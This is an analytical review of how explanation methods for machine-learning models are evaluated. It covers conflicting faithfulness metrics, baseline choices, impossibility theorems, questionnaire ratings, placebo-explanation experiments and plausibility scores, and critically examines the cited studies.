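A scores better than B on the deletion test but gets the worst possible score on the correlation test. Neither explanation contains a mistake. A gives the exact SHAP values for this model, if unknown features count as 0. B comes from occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and reports the drop in the model's output. B scores perfectly on the correlation test because the test repeats the calculation that produced B.

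The correlation result also depends on the size of the sets. With two features in each set, deleting x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1.0, and deleting x₃ with either of the others lowers it by 0.1. A's attributions for those sets add up to 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, and B's to 0, 0.1 and 0.1. Now A scores +1 and B scores −1, even though the model, the input, the explanations and the name of the metric are unchanged.

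The conflict arises because x₁ and x₂ are redundant, and redundancy is common in real data. If a drain and a displaced lung edge are each enough to trigger a pneumothorax flag, hiding one of them may barely change the score. The conflict can also arise with functions less unusual than a maximum. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features in which restoring a feature never lowers the output. They score three explanations of the same prediction on infidelity, sufficiency (how far the output drops when only the top two features remain) and comprehensiveness (how far it drops when those two are removed). Each explanation scores best on a different metric.

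Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but readers can take the same list of numbers as a prediction of what happens when each feature changes, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few that matter most. The worked example supports this conclusion, since A and B are each accurate under a different reading. This ambiguity doesn't explain every disagreement, though. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some metrics also measure their target badly, and much of that error comes from the baseline.

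### What replaces a deleted feature

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so software cannot delete one. Instead, it can paint the pixel black, give it the average colour, blur it or add noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice can determine which explanation method scores best, even for a model that only computes a weighted sum of its features.

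For f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.1, 1), setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 0.3 and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 1, so the best deletion order starts with x₂. If deletion instead lowers each feature by the same random amount on average, deleting x₁ lowers the output three times as much as deleting x₂, and the best order starts with x₁. Methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, including occlusion and Integrated Gradients, therefore score best with the zero baseline, while methods that report the weight alone, such as plain gradients, score best with the noise. Picard and colleagues state the second result for noise between 0 and 1, but their proof contains a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the reverse order gets the lowest deletion score. Their broader point still holds, because the baseline determines which order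 is best.

They then tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet. The methods' ranking under deletion depended heavily on the baseline. Under insertion, which they tested with 11 baselines and 14,000 explanations, the ranking was much steadier.

Picard and colleagues found a reason for insertion's steadiness that weakens the case for preferring it. They measured how unnatural each partly replaced image was by its distance from the nearest training image, using the network's internal features. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones. Insertion starts with an all-baseline image, so a method scores well if it quickly turns this strange image into one the network can handle. That may have little to do with why the network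 classified the original photograph as it did.

Unnatural inputs are a problem for every metric that removes features. A chest X-ray with black squares over a third of it is unlike anything in the training set. If the model's score falls, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar squares, and the metric can't distinguish between them. A network may also respond to a patch that looks empty to a person. Picard and colleagues gave the model images made entirely of a baseline, the fill that replaces removed features, and for most baselines it still predicted some class with confidence.

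Researchers have proposed several repairs, but each has a drawback. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the model on images with the highlighted pixels already removed. This makes the inputs familiar, but it tests a new model, which may rely on different features from the original. Another repair uses an image generator to fill the gap with something realistic. Picard and colleagues point out the problem with a well-known example, a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful explanation highlights the snow, but the generator replaces it with more snow, so the score barely moves and the metric penalizes a correct explanation. Another team proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more stable measure, but the ranking still shifted when Picard and colleagues tried it with ten baselines.

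None of the existing baselines they tested both removed information well and kept the images familiar. They therefore built their own, an image optimized so that the network's last layer receives only zeros. It balanced the two aims better. But they judged information removal by how far the network's output scores fell, and an image designed to send the last layer only zeros is almost bound to do well on that measure. Without a ground truth, they also could not show that rankings made with the new baseline are more accurate.

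Researchers disagree about how a good baseline should affect the output. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compares explanation methods for models that read scanned documents. Saifullah and colleagues tried several replacements for words, positions and image patches, and kept those that reduced the model's accuracy least. They reasoned that all replacements remove information, so any extra loss of accuracy probably comes from unnatural inputs. Picard and colleagues prefer a baseline that lowers the output a lot, provided that the image stays familiar. Both arguments are sensible, but a replacement that barely reduces accuracy may also have removed very little information.

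The same choice appears outside image classification. US lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the rejection. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official commentary on the rule gives two example methods for finding those reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two methods could give different main reasons for rejecting someone with a short credit history and high debts.

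### How far the metrics agree

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, produced one of the early systematic comparisons. They scored explanations of image classifiers and of models that judge whether film reviews are positive, using five metrics:

- the average drop in output as the highlighted features go (deletion, with the sign reversed)
- the area between that curve and the one from removing the least important features first
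- consensus, the similarity to an average of explanations from several models
- infidelity
- how well the explanation matches a patch that the researchers had planted in the image to determine the label.

The ten correlations between pairs of metrics range from −0.17 to 0.59, with a median of about 0.3, when infidelity is reversed so that a positive correlation always means agreement. Four are below 0.1. The first two metrics correlate at only 0.29, even though one is part of the other.

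These figures pool different models as well as different methods. Some models produce higher scores whatever the explanation, which can obscure agreement between metrics. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) avoids this by ranking methods separately for each model and dataset, as a developer choosing between them would. It builds a small predictor from each explanation and tests how well that predictor works on new data. Rankings by this measure correlated moderately with those by faithfulness correlation (0.45) and infidelity (0.43), so two metrics can still easily rank different methods first.

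Klein and colleagues found larger conflicts. On images, a method that traces relevance through a network's attention layers ranked first of 17 on three faithfulness metrics, sixteenth on two and last on another. To see whether such spreads were typical, they tested whether the metrics' ranks for a method varied significantly less than random ranks would. The ranks usually did for SHAP-type methods, but in only about 27% of cases for four others, including occlusion. The metrics may still have agreed somewhat in the other 73%, since a test on a handful of ranks easily misses modest agreement. The amount of disagreement hardly changed with the dataset or the type of network, so a researcher cannot avoid it by picking a different model.

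The most recent of these comparisons, by Saifullah and colleagues, is more encouraging. It tested 13 explanation methods on four models and eight datasets. Five of its faithfulness metrics, including versions of deletion, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation, ranked the methods very similarly. Infidelity and monotonicity agreed with none of the others. Monotonicity gives only a pass or a fail, and slight noise made nearly every explanation fail. Infidelity gave almost the same score to most methods. Yet in M4, infidelity was among the metrics that agreed best with others, so a metric that is useless in one setting can still be informative in another.

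The five metrics may agree strongly because they all replaced the same groups of features with the same baselines, whether or not they track faithfulness. Occlusion, the method that scored best overall, also makes its explanations by replacing features with those baselines, so its high score may mainly show that it resembles the test. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) raises a similar worry about LIME, which alters inputs much as the deletion metrics do.

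### One metric in four programs

Two researchers who report the same metric may still have computed different things. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, took a single handwritten digit, explained a classifier's answer with three methods and calculated infidelity with four programs, leaving the settings at their defaults:

| Program | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Plain gradients |
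|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

The same explanation scores 10 in one program and more than five million in another. Le and colleagues attribute the gap to the programs' different default ways of disturbing the input. All four programs rank the three methods in the same order, which is reassuring, although one digit is too little evidence that they always would. The gaps between methods vary widely, however. Plain gradients look about 5% worse than GradientSHAP in Captum and about 200 times worse in Quantus. A reader might therefore call the two methods equivalent or discard plain gradients, depending on which program produced the scores.

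The Quantus guidelines say that the original inventors have not verified the library's versions of their metrics. They add that differences are likely because papers often come without code or leave out settings, and sometimes give no mathematical definition. They also list choices that can change the outcome, such as whether to keep the minus signs on negative attributions.

### Testing the metrics themselves

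One simple check is to score a random explanation. Li and colleagues did this for ResNet-50:

| Explanation | Output drop (higher is better) | Area between curves (higher) | Consensus (higher) | Infidelity (lower) | Match with planted patch (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 0.835 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 0.812 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 0.820 | 2.323 | 0.998 |
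| Random values | 0.599 | 0.008 | – | 3.015 | 0.078 |

On the first metric, random values get 95% of Grad-CAM's score. Masking pixels probably damages the image wherever they are, so the output falls even when the explanation is meaningless. The area between the curves largely cancels this effect, because masking the least important pixels damages the image too. Random values score almost nothing on that metric. A paper that reported only the output drop, without a random control, could make a worthless heatmap look good.

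Richard Tomsett and colleagues ran broader checks in 2020 using reliability tests from psychology, where researchers routinely check whether two questionnaires measure the same trait. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the team found that several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other, that one metric often ranked a method highest while another ranked it lowest, and that some results depended strongly on settings the metrics' inventors had not documented.

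MetaQuantus, which Anna Hedström and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this kind of checking into a standard procedure. It applies tiny and severe disturbances to the input or the model's weights and measures how the metric responds. The scores and the ranking of methods should stay roughly the same after a tiny disturbance, but the scores should change noticeably after one severe enough to change what the model does. The procedure combines the results into a number between 0 and 1, so a researcher can compare metrics, or settings of one metric, without knowing the right explanation.

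This can expose a metric that responds to noise or fails to respond to anything, but it can't establish that a steady, responsive metric measures faithfulness. In the worked example, changing x₁ from 1 to 1.01 leaves A's correlation with the single-feature drops at about −0.996, and A still scores better on deletion. Both metrics are stable under this small change, yet they still contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that knowing how reliably a metric measures something doesn't tell us whether it is the right thing to measure.

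Planted features come closer to a real test, but they can be too easy. With Li and colleagues' patch, all three real methods scored at least 0.998, so the test distinguished them from random values but not usefully from one another.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves limits on what people can learn from some explanations, no matter how carefully the explanations are computed. The theorems concern methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often present as strengths. Saifullah and colleagues, for example, include completeness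 among their evaluation metrics.

The difficulty appears even with one feature. The models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so any complete method must assign the feature +1 in both cases. If the input rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 but g falls to 0.88. The attribution is correct for both models, but a user cannot tell from it whether a slightly higher input would raise or lower the output.

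Bilodeau and colleagues showed that this is a general problem for model classes as flexible as neural networks. Someone who uses a complete and linear method to judge how the output responds to a small change in a feature, or whether the model ignores a feature, may do no better than guessing at random. For example, a rejected applicant might see a negative attribution for the size of a loan and wrongly conclude that they should ask for less.

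The theorems show that such attributions can't be guaranteed to answer these questions for every network in the class, but SHAP values may still be informative for a particular trained network that behaves simply enough. The theorems do not cover methods that lack the two properties, such as the plain gradient, which by definition answers the question about very small changes. It is also still possible to test the model directly by changing the feature and recording the output, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend once the user's question is clear. The theorems do show that a method can perfectly satisfy an attractive mathematical condition and still not help with a practical question, so a metric that rewards the condition can't establish that a method is useful. They do not prove that a valid measure of explanation quality is impossible.

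### Choosing the metric that favours a method

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually choose which metrics to report. Using Li and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, a supporter of Grad-CAM could report the area between the curves, the consensus score and the planted patch, where Grad-CAM ranks first on all three. A supporter of Integrated Gradients could report the output drop, and a supporter of SmoothGrad could report infidelity. Each could use accurate results to claim that their preferred method is the most faithful.

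More metrics give an author more chances to find one that ranks a preferred method first. In Klein and colleagues' image rankings, at least six of the 17 methods came first on at least one of the 11 faithfulness metrics. One of the six, layer-wise relevance propagation, came first on sufficiency but eleventh or lower on the other ten. If every ranking were independent and random, a given method would have about a 49% chance of coming first on at least one of the 11. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the chance, but each also has several settings to try. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* used 50 random sets covering 30% of the features for faithfulness correlation, and 50 random disturbances of a fixed size for infidelity. It reports these settings, but another paper could reasonably use others, and in the worked example, changing only the size of the sets moved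 the score from −1 to +1.

Sometimes a method's design guarantees it the top score on a metric. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons for refusing a loan. Their method uses a relative of SHAP to divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant among the factors, then names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this always selects the reasons with the highest possible score on one version of faithfulness correlation. A lender using the method could therefore report the best possible faithfulness on that metric for every applicant, but this would not show whether the metric suits the purpose of the refusal notice.

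Averaging several metrics helps less than it seems to, because the result depends on which metrics someone chooses to include. If five of them delete features in much the same way, the average counts one view of faithfulness five times. Klein and colleagues call the general problem selection bias, and add that an average hides how much the metrics disagreed. They report the spread of a method's ranks beside its average rank, so readers can tell a consistently mediocre method from one that is first on some metrics and last on others.

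A researcher can do this without being dishonest. If she believes in her method and sees it finish last on infidelity, she can find good reasons to distrust the metric: the baseline is unnatural, the program's defaults are odd, and other teams have found it uninformative. But if she looks for such faults only when her method loses, she will keep the metrics that favor it. Saifullah and colleagues also rejected infidelity, but they published its scores and rejected it because it barely separated most of the methods, not because of which method it ranked last.

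## What people's ratings of explanations measure

Since automatic metrics often disagree, researchers also ask people to rate explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review of 97 papers that tested explanations on people, groups what they measured into trust, understanding, usability and how well people perform with the AI. Researchers have to watch people work to measure performance, but they can measure the other three with only a questionnaire, which is cheap and shows how an explanation comes across to its readers. Whether a questionnaire can also show that the explanation is good depends on the questions and on why people give high ratings.

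### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed two of the commonly used questionnaires, one for satisfaction and one for trust. In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), they define satisfaction as the degree to which people feel they understand the system. *Features of Explainability* (2022) includes versions of both questionnaires for rating an app. A third questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, comes from *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (2019).

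| Questionnaire | What people rate | Some of its statements |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation Satisfaction Scale (8 statements) | The explanation | "This explanation of how the app works seems complete." |
| Trust scale (8 statements) | The system | "I am confident in the app." "I am wary of the app" (scored in reverse). |
| System Causability Scale (10 statements) | The explanation and its delivery | "I found the explanations helped me to understand causality." |

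None of these statements is about whether the explanation describes the model accurately, which respondents would have no way of knowing. The closest is a statement on the satisfaction scale that the explanation helps the person decide when to trust the app and when not to. A researcher could test that ability by mixing in wrong outputs and counting how many of them people catch, but the scale measures only whether people feel able to do it. Researchers still use the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave all its participants the same eight statements, slightly reworded.

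A high trust score is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. If a heatmap persuades doctors to trust a pneumothorax model that detects chest drains instead of the condition itself, the score rises but their patients are worse off.

The System Causability Scale follows the format of an older questionnaire about the usability of industrial systems. The scale's inventors illustrated it with one doctor's ratings of a medical risk calculator. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticises both questionnaires for putting brevity before validity. Some of the Causability Scale's statements favour explanations that fit what a doctor already knows, such as "I was able to use the explanations with my knowledge base." In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), different versions of an explanation got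 similar scores on the scale, perhaps because each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

Hoffman and colleagues did more than most to test their satisfaction scale, but the evidence for it is weak. They asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, while the minimum in the guideline they cite is 0.50. They then dropped the only negatively worded statement, which many people had found confusing. All eight remaining statements are positive, so someone who tends to agree with everything will look satisfied.

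Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control, and the bad versions included irrelevant details and false statements. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large gap but only marginally significant with so few people. The version of the scale in common use has eight statements rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 40 points, so either the volunteers used a different version or the figures contain an error. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that the scale is valid, but the test shows at most that people can recognize a clearly bad explanation of a familiar device, which is much easier than recognizing a polished but inaccurate explanation of a neural network.

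*XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes a more thorough process, in which XAI experts judged the questionnaire's statements and a pilot study checked, among other things, whether people gave similar answers when asked again. These checks make a questionnaire a more reliable measure of people's experience, but it can still be a poor measure of their understanding. Michael Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their understanding of a model lower after being tested on it, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recount in *Beyond Satisfaction*.

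### Comparing ratings with automatic metrics

Ratings and automatic metrics could still support each other. If explanations that score well on a metric also please people, developers could use the metric as a cheap substitute for a survey. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of agreement in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*

Liedeker and colleagues trained three classifiers on public data. One separated edible from poisonous mushrooms, one sorted people into seven levels of obesity, and one detected heart disease. They used a single method to generate counterfactuals for all three, for example by changing a mushroom's listed features until the classifier's answer switched from poisonous to edible. They then chose 85 counterfactuals that covered a range of metric values, 30 each for mushrooms and obesity and 25 for heart disease.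 They recruited participants online and analysed ratings from 167 of them. Each person rated 12 explanations, so each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings.

Participants rated on a four-point scale whether the model's prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Their answers to the five questions were so strongly correlated that Liedeker and colleagues averaged them into one quality score, which they took to measure a coherent idea of quality. But participants may instead have formed one overall impression and based every answer on it. Answers to the accuracy question followed the same pattern as the rest, even though it was about the prediction rather than the explanation.

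The researchers compared the ratings with seven metrics:

- sparsity, the number of features that the counterfactual changes
- proximity, the total size of the changes
- closeness, the distance from the altered case to real cases in the training data
- diversity, how independent the changed features are of one another
- oracle score, how confidently the model and a second model both assign the altered case to its new class
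- trust score, how much closer the altered case lies to its new class than to any other class
- completeness, how much of the SHAP importance of the top five features belongs to features that the counterfactual changes.

Only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating across all 85 explanations (r = 0.307). This score measures distances between data points, not people's trust in the model. It accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings, and with 85 explanations the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.49. The other six correlations were all between -0.1 and 0.1.

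Those overall figures combine larger effects that partly cancel out. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several of the ratings, at −0.38 to −0.64. In the obesity dataset, diversity, completeness and the trust score correlated positively with several ratings, at 0.37 to 0.52. So counterfactuals that changed a more varied set of features tended to get lower ratings for mushrooms and higher ratings for obesity. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with any rating. With only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the correlations would vary quite a lot by chance, but probably not from −0.38 to 0.37.

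The direction of these correlations is less certain than their size. The questionnaire's scale ran from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so a low number was a good rating. Liedeker and colleagues interpret the mushroom results as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. That is right only if they reversed the numbers before calculating the correlations, and they do not say that they did. If they didn't, people rated larger changes to the mushrooms as better, and a high trust score went with worse ratings. Either way, the metrics and ratings agreed weakly overall and inconsistently between datasets.

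Liedeker and colleagues also tested whether several metrics together predict ratings better than any one alone. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model, and tested each model on explanations not used to fit it. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average rating every time, and negative for worse ones. Average R² was negative for the four kinds of model with reported averages, ranging from −0.47 for random forests to −1.87 for XGBoost. The fifth kind often failed to produce a result. In the example they examine most closely, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest used three metrics and reached an R² of 0.33. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

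Liedeker and colleagues see this as a sign of a structural mismatch between metrics and human judgement, but a shortage of data could explain much of it. For heart disease, each statistical model had only about 20 explanations to learn from and five to predict. A linear model with seven inputs could easily score below zero on so little data even if the metrics really accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings. The 0.33 is also the best of 127 attempts, so part of it is probably luck.

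The researchers report that, for each dataset, the study had an 80% chance of finding a correlation of at least 0.50, or a combination of metrics with an R² of at least 0.40. To detect an R² of 0.15 with the same reliability, they would have needed about 89 explanations per dataset. They argue, fairly, that only a strong correlation would make a metric a good substitute for people's ratings. The study is decent evidence that none of the seven metrics can replace a survey across tasks like these, but it doesn't show that the metrics contain no useful information.

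Agreement between automatic scores and people's ratings is similarly weak for other kinds of explanation. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier comparisons, mostly of explanations written in sentences. In one, the best of ten automatic scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.29. In another, the best of eleven reached 0.39. People's ratings of clarity and informativeness in that second comparison correlated with each other at 0.82, which could again be because people rate their general impression.

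Weak agreement between metrics and ratings could result from problems with either. The metrics may miss what people need from an explanation, or people may like explanations for reasons that have little to do with quality. The ratings may also be noisy. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, individual participants agreed poorly with one another, and even the average ratings were only modestly reliable. Unreliable ratings lower the correlation with every metric, however good the metric is.

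The researchers used only counterfactuals that changed the model's output, so all 85 were true in the basic sense that matters for a counterfactual. Participants still rated some higher than others, so they weren't rating whether the explanation was true of the model. They may have been judging other qualities that matter, such as whether it was clear or useful.

### Explanations that explain nothing

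Some researchers test explanations the way medical trials test drugs, by comparing them with a placebo. The placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no information about the model. If people rate it as highly as the real one, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

The idea of a placebo explanation comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. A researcher asked to go ahead of someone at a photocopier, sometimes giving an empty reason such as needing to make copies. When the favour was small, people accepted the empty reason about as readily as a real one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues applied the method to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They divided 30 people into three groups, which used a food recommendation app with no explanations, placebo explanations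 or real ones. The placebo explanations raised trust about as much as the real ones, but with so few people, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference between them.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen expected the same of satisfaction. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), they report an experiment in which online workers practised chess puzzles with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. One group got the recommended move with no explanation. A second got placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third got explanations that taught a tactic, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

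People who received the useful explanations scored significantly higher on the test than those who received placebos. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the explanations or how much they thought the explanations had helped. A researcher who had only collected ratings would have had no evidence that the useful explanations were better.

Shymanski and colleagues go further in their abstract, concluding that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality. The experiment doesn't support that, because neither kind of explanation made people significantly more satisfied than no explanation. If anything, the group without explanations was the most satisfied. They acknowledge that their hypothesis failed, and suggest that the explanations annoyed people because the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. Only 96 people answered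 the survey, so the lack of a significant difference between the placebo and useful explanations doesn't show that people liked them equally.

Their second experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tests that more directly. They divided 189 people equally into three groups and asked them to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. A typical placebo said that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefit in the long run. The useful version added that the person would live long, so it was worth waiting for higher monthly payments. After ten practice cases, people took a test without help:

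| | No explanations | Placebo explanations | Useful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on the test, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The useful explanations again did significantly better than the placebos. Compared with no explanations, they significantly raised people's accuracy bonus, but the difference in average error fell just short of significance. This time, Shymanski and colleagues also tested whether satisfaction was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the AI assistant was (p = 0.048). But two of the three statements in that measure were about enjoying the assistant or working with it, and only one was about the explanations.

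The researchers could show neither a difference nor equivalence between the two groups in how much people said the explanations had helped. People who gave higher ratings tended to make smaller errors on the test (r = −0.32), so their ratings were somewhat related to what they had learned. But these people might have done well with any explanation, and perhaps they credited the assistant with their own success. Placebo explanations again made people no more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did.

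These experiments show that a test can detect a difference between explanations that people's opinions don't reflect. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the useful explanations taught people about chess or pensions rather than describing how a machine-learning model had reached its output, and the placebos were empty rather than false. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) reports a harsher test. Participants used SHAP values to judge the size of a model's error, and some also read a written explanation of either the case in front of them or a randomly chosen different one. Explanations of the right case raised people's confidence compared with having no written explanation, while the increase from explanations of the wrong case fell just short of significance (p = 0.051). The two kinds did not differ significantly from each other, and neither made people measurably more accurate.

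Other studies disagree about whether adding an explanation raises trust, but two found that it did. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 people trusted a system more when it came with an explanation, whether as a picture, rules or text. Their scores for how well they understood the system and could predict it did not rise consistently. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024) reports that 162 people trusted an unreliable system more when it gave potentially misleading explanations than when it gave only its prediction.

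In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a software agent less when given full explanations of its choices than when given none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people convincing but unfaithful explanations of an AI's judgment of whether a Eurovision song was a winner. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than without any. Research reviewed by Shymanski and colleagues suggests that the source of an explanation matters too. In a study by Bingjie Liu, placebo explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human but not when they thought they came from a machine.

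An empty or misleading explanation can raise ratings, but doesn't always, so a researcher who compares a new explanation method only with giving no explanation can't tell whether the explanation's content made the difference. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, a 2025 ICML paper, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues examined 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found with their keyword filter, and concluded that most of the studies were weak. They criticize studies for omitting baselines or placebo explanations, for giving too little information for others to repeat them, and for often using participants and tasks that bore little resemblance to the real users and setting. More user studies alone would therefore not fill the gap that automatic metrics leave, because many existing studies can't show what caused a high rating.

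### Scoring explanations by how right they look

Some evaluations score explanations on their plausibility. For example, researchers measure how much a heatmap overlaps with radiologists' outlines. For text, they compare the words an explanation highlights with the words people have marked, and often report an F1 score. This score combines the share of highlighted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the explanation highlighted. Less formally, researchers ask an expert whether the explanations make sense.

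Both versions give higher scores to explanations that match what people expected. Suppose a pneumothorax model relies on the lung edge in 70 out of 100 X-rays and on a drain in the other 30, and radiologists have outlined the lung edge in all of them. An accurate heatmap method highlights what the model used, so it matches the radiologists on 70% of the images. A method that always highlights the lung edge, whatever the model used, matches them on 100%. A developer who chooses the higher-scoring method gets heatmaps that contain no information about the model and can miss its faulty reliance on the drain.

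Developers can easily argue in a circle. They trust the heatmap method because it highlights the areas a doctor would look at, and then trust the model because the heatmaps show that it uses those areas.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) describes how this can affect ratings. The researchers used BERT, a language model that answered questions by selecting a phrase from a short passage. First, 40 people answered questions of the same kind, and either explained their answers in writing or highlighted the words that supported them. Then 136 other people judged whether each answer in a series was right, and most of these people were given one type of explanation to help them. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers told all 136 that an AI had produced every answer and explanation, even when people had.

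Participants rated the human highlights as more helpful than heatmaps from either of two XAI methods, and 1.2 points higher than Integrated Gradients on a five-point scale. But people had made the highlights to justify their own answers, so the highlights could not have described how BERT worked. Anyone who used these ratings to choose an explanation of BERT would still have chosen the human highlights.

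Participants also rated the human highlights higher in quality than the Integrated Gradients heatmaps, but only when the answer was right. Pafla and colleagues infer that people tend to agree on which words should support a right answer, and prefer explanations that highlight those words. They call this "explanation confirmation bias". However, they didn't ask participants beforehand which words they expected, so they didn't directly measure whether the highlights matched those expectations.

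Their results could also mean simply that people preferred explanations that were quick to use. One control condition highlighted only the AI's answer in the passage, and participants found this about as helpful as the human highlights. Both kinds of highlight showed people where to look, while the machine heatmaps could scatter 15 highlighted words across the passage.

The researchers' account of their own behaviour is more direct evidence. Before the experiment, they looked through the machine heatmaps and thought highly of those that highlighted the words they would have chosen. The others left them "disappointed and frustrated". This is only one team's recollection, but even these specialists, who were studying how people judge explanations, noticed that they were using agreement as a test of quality.

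People who trusted the AI more were worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (r = −0.38), and so were those who found the explanations more helpful (r = −0.26). The study's design partly explains this, since half the answers were wrong and anyone who tended to accept them would do badly. Participants also rated explanations of right answers as better and more helpful than explanations of wrong ones, so their ratings partly reflected the answer being explained.

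### Why plausibility may still matter

An accurate explanation is useless if nobody can follow it. Schuff and colleagues draw on a theory by the psychologist Denis Hilton, who treats explanation as a conversation in which someone finds the cause and then communicates it to someone else. In earlier work, Schuff and colleagues had found that communication can fail because irrelevant details, such as the length of a word, distort what people take from heatmaps over text. They also point out that people won't use an explanation they dislike, even one that would help them. So they want evaluators to score how useful an explanation seems separately from how useful it is.

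This is a good argument for asking people about explanations, but it supports measuring whether they understand an explanation rather than whether they agree with it. Suppose a heatmap highlights a drain. A radiologist can understand that the model is using the drain and still give the explanation a low plausibility score, because she thinks this is a ridiculous way to detect a collapsed lung. A researcher could instead ask her what the model relied on and compare her answer with the heatmap. That would test whether she understood the heatmap, but not whether the heatmap correctly shows what the model relied on.

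Ratings may not separate how understandable an explanation is from how plausible it is. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, people's answers about the two were closely correlated. Readers' starting assumptions also affect ratings. One participant in an experiment by Schuff and colleagues wrote, "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." Someone who began by assuming the system was right could give the same explanation a much higher rating.

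### When a proxy becomes the target

That experiment also examined what happens when researchers compete on an overlap score. HotpotQA is a public contest for systems that answer questions using parts of ten Wikipedia articles. Each system must also list the sentences that support its answer, which serve as its explanation. The contest ranks systems by how closely both the answer and the sentences match the ones people chose.

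Schuff and colleagues took ten systems from the contest and added five artificial ones, such as one that gave right answers with random supporting sentences. They recruited 75 people, five for each system, and asked them to rate whether the explanations helped them decide if an answer was correct and understand how the system had reached it. Scores for the answers correlated with how correct people thought the answers were. Scores for the explanations correlated much more weakly with people's ratings, mostly below 0.5, and in a statistical analysis no explanation score clearly corresponded to a particular rating.

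Schuff and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the contest's ranking score and the ratings for systems submitted within the same twelve months, moving the period forward step by step. The correlation was moderately positive among the earlier systems, but it fell over time and became negative for some ratings. They interpret this as an example of Goodhart's law.

The contest publishes many examples in which people have already marked the supporting sentences, so a team can easily raise its score by training its system to predict which sentences people would mark. The system's explanations can then score higher without having any more to do with how it found the answer.

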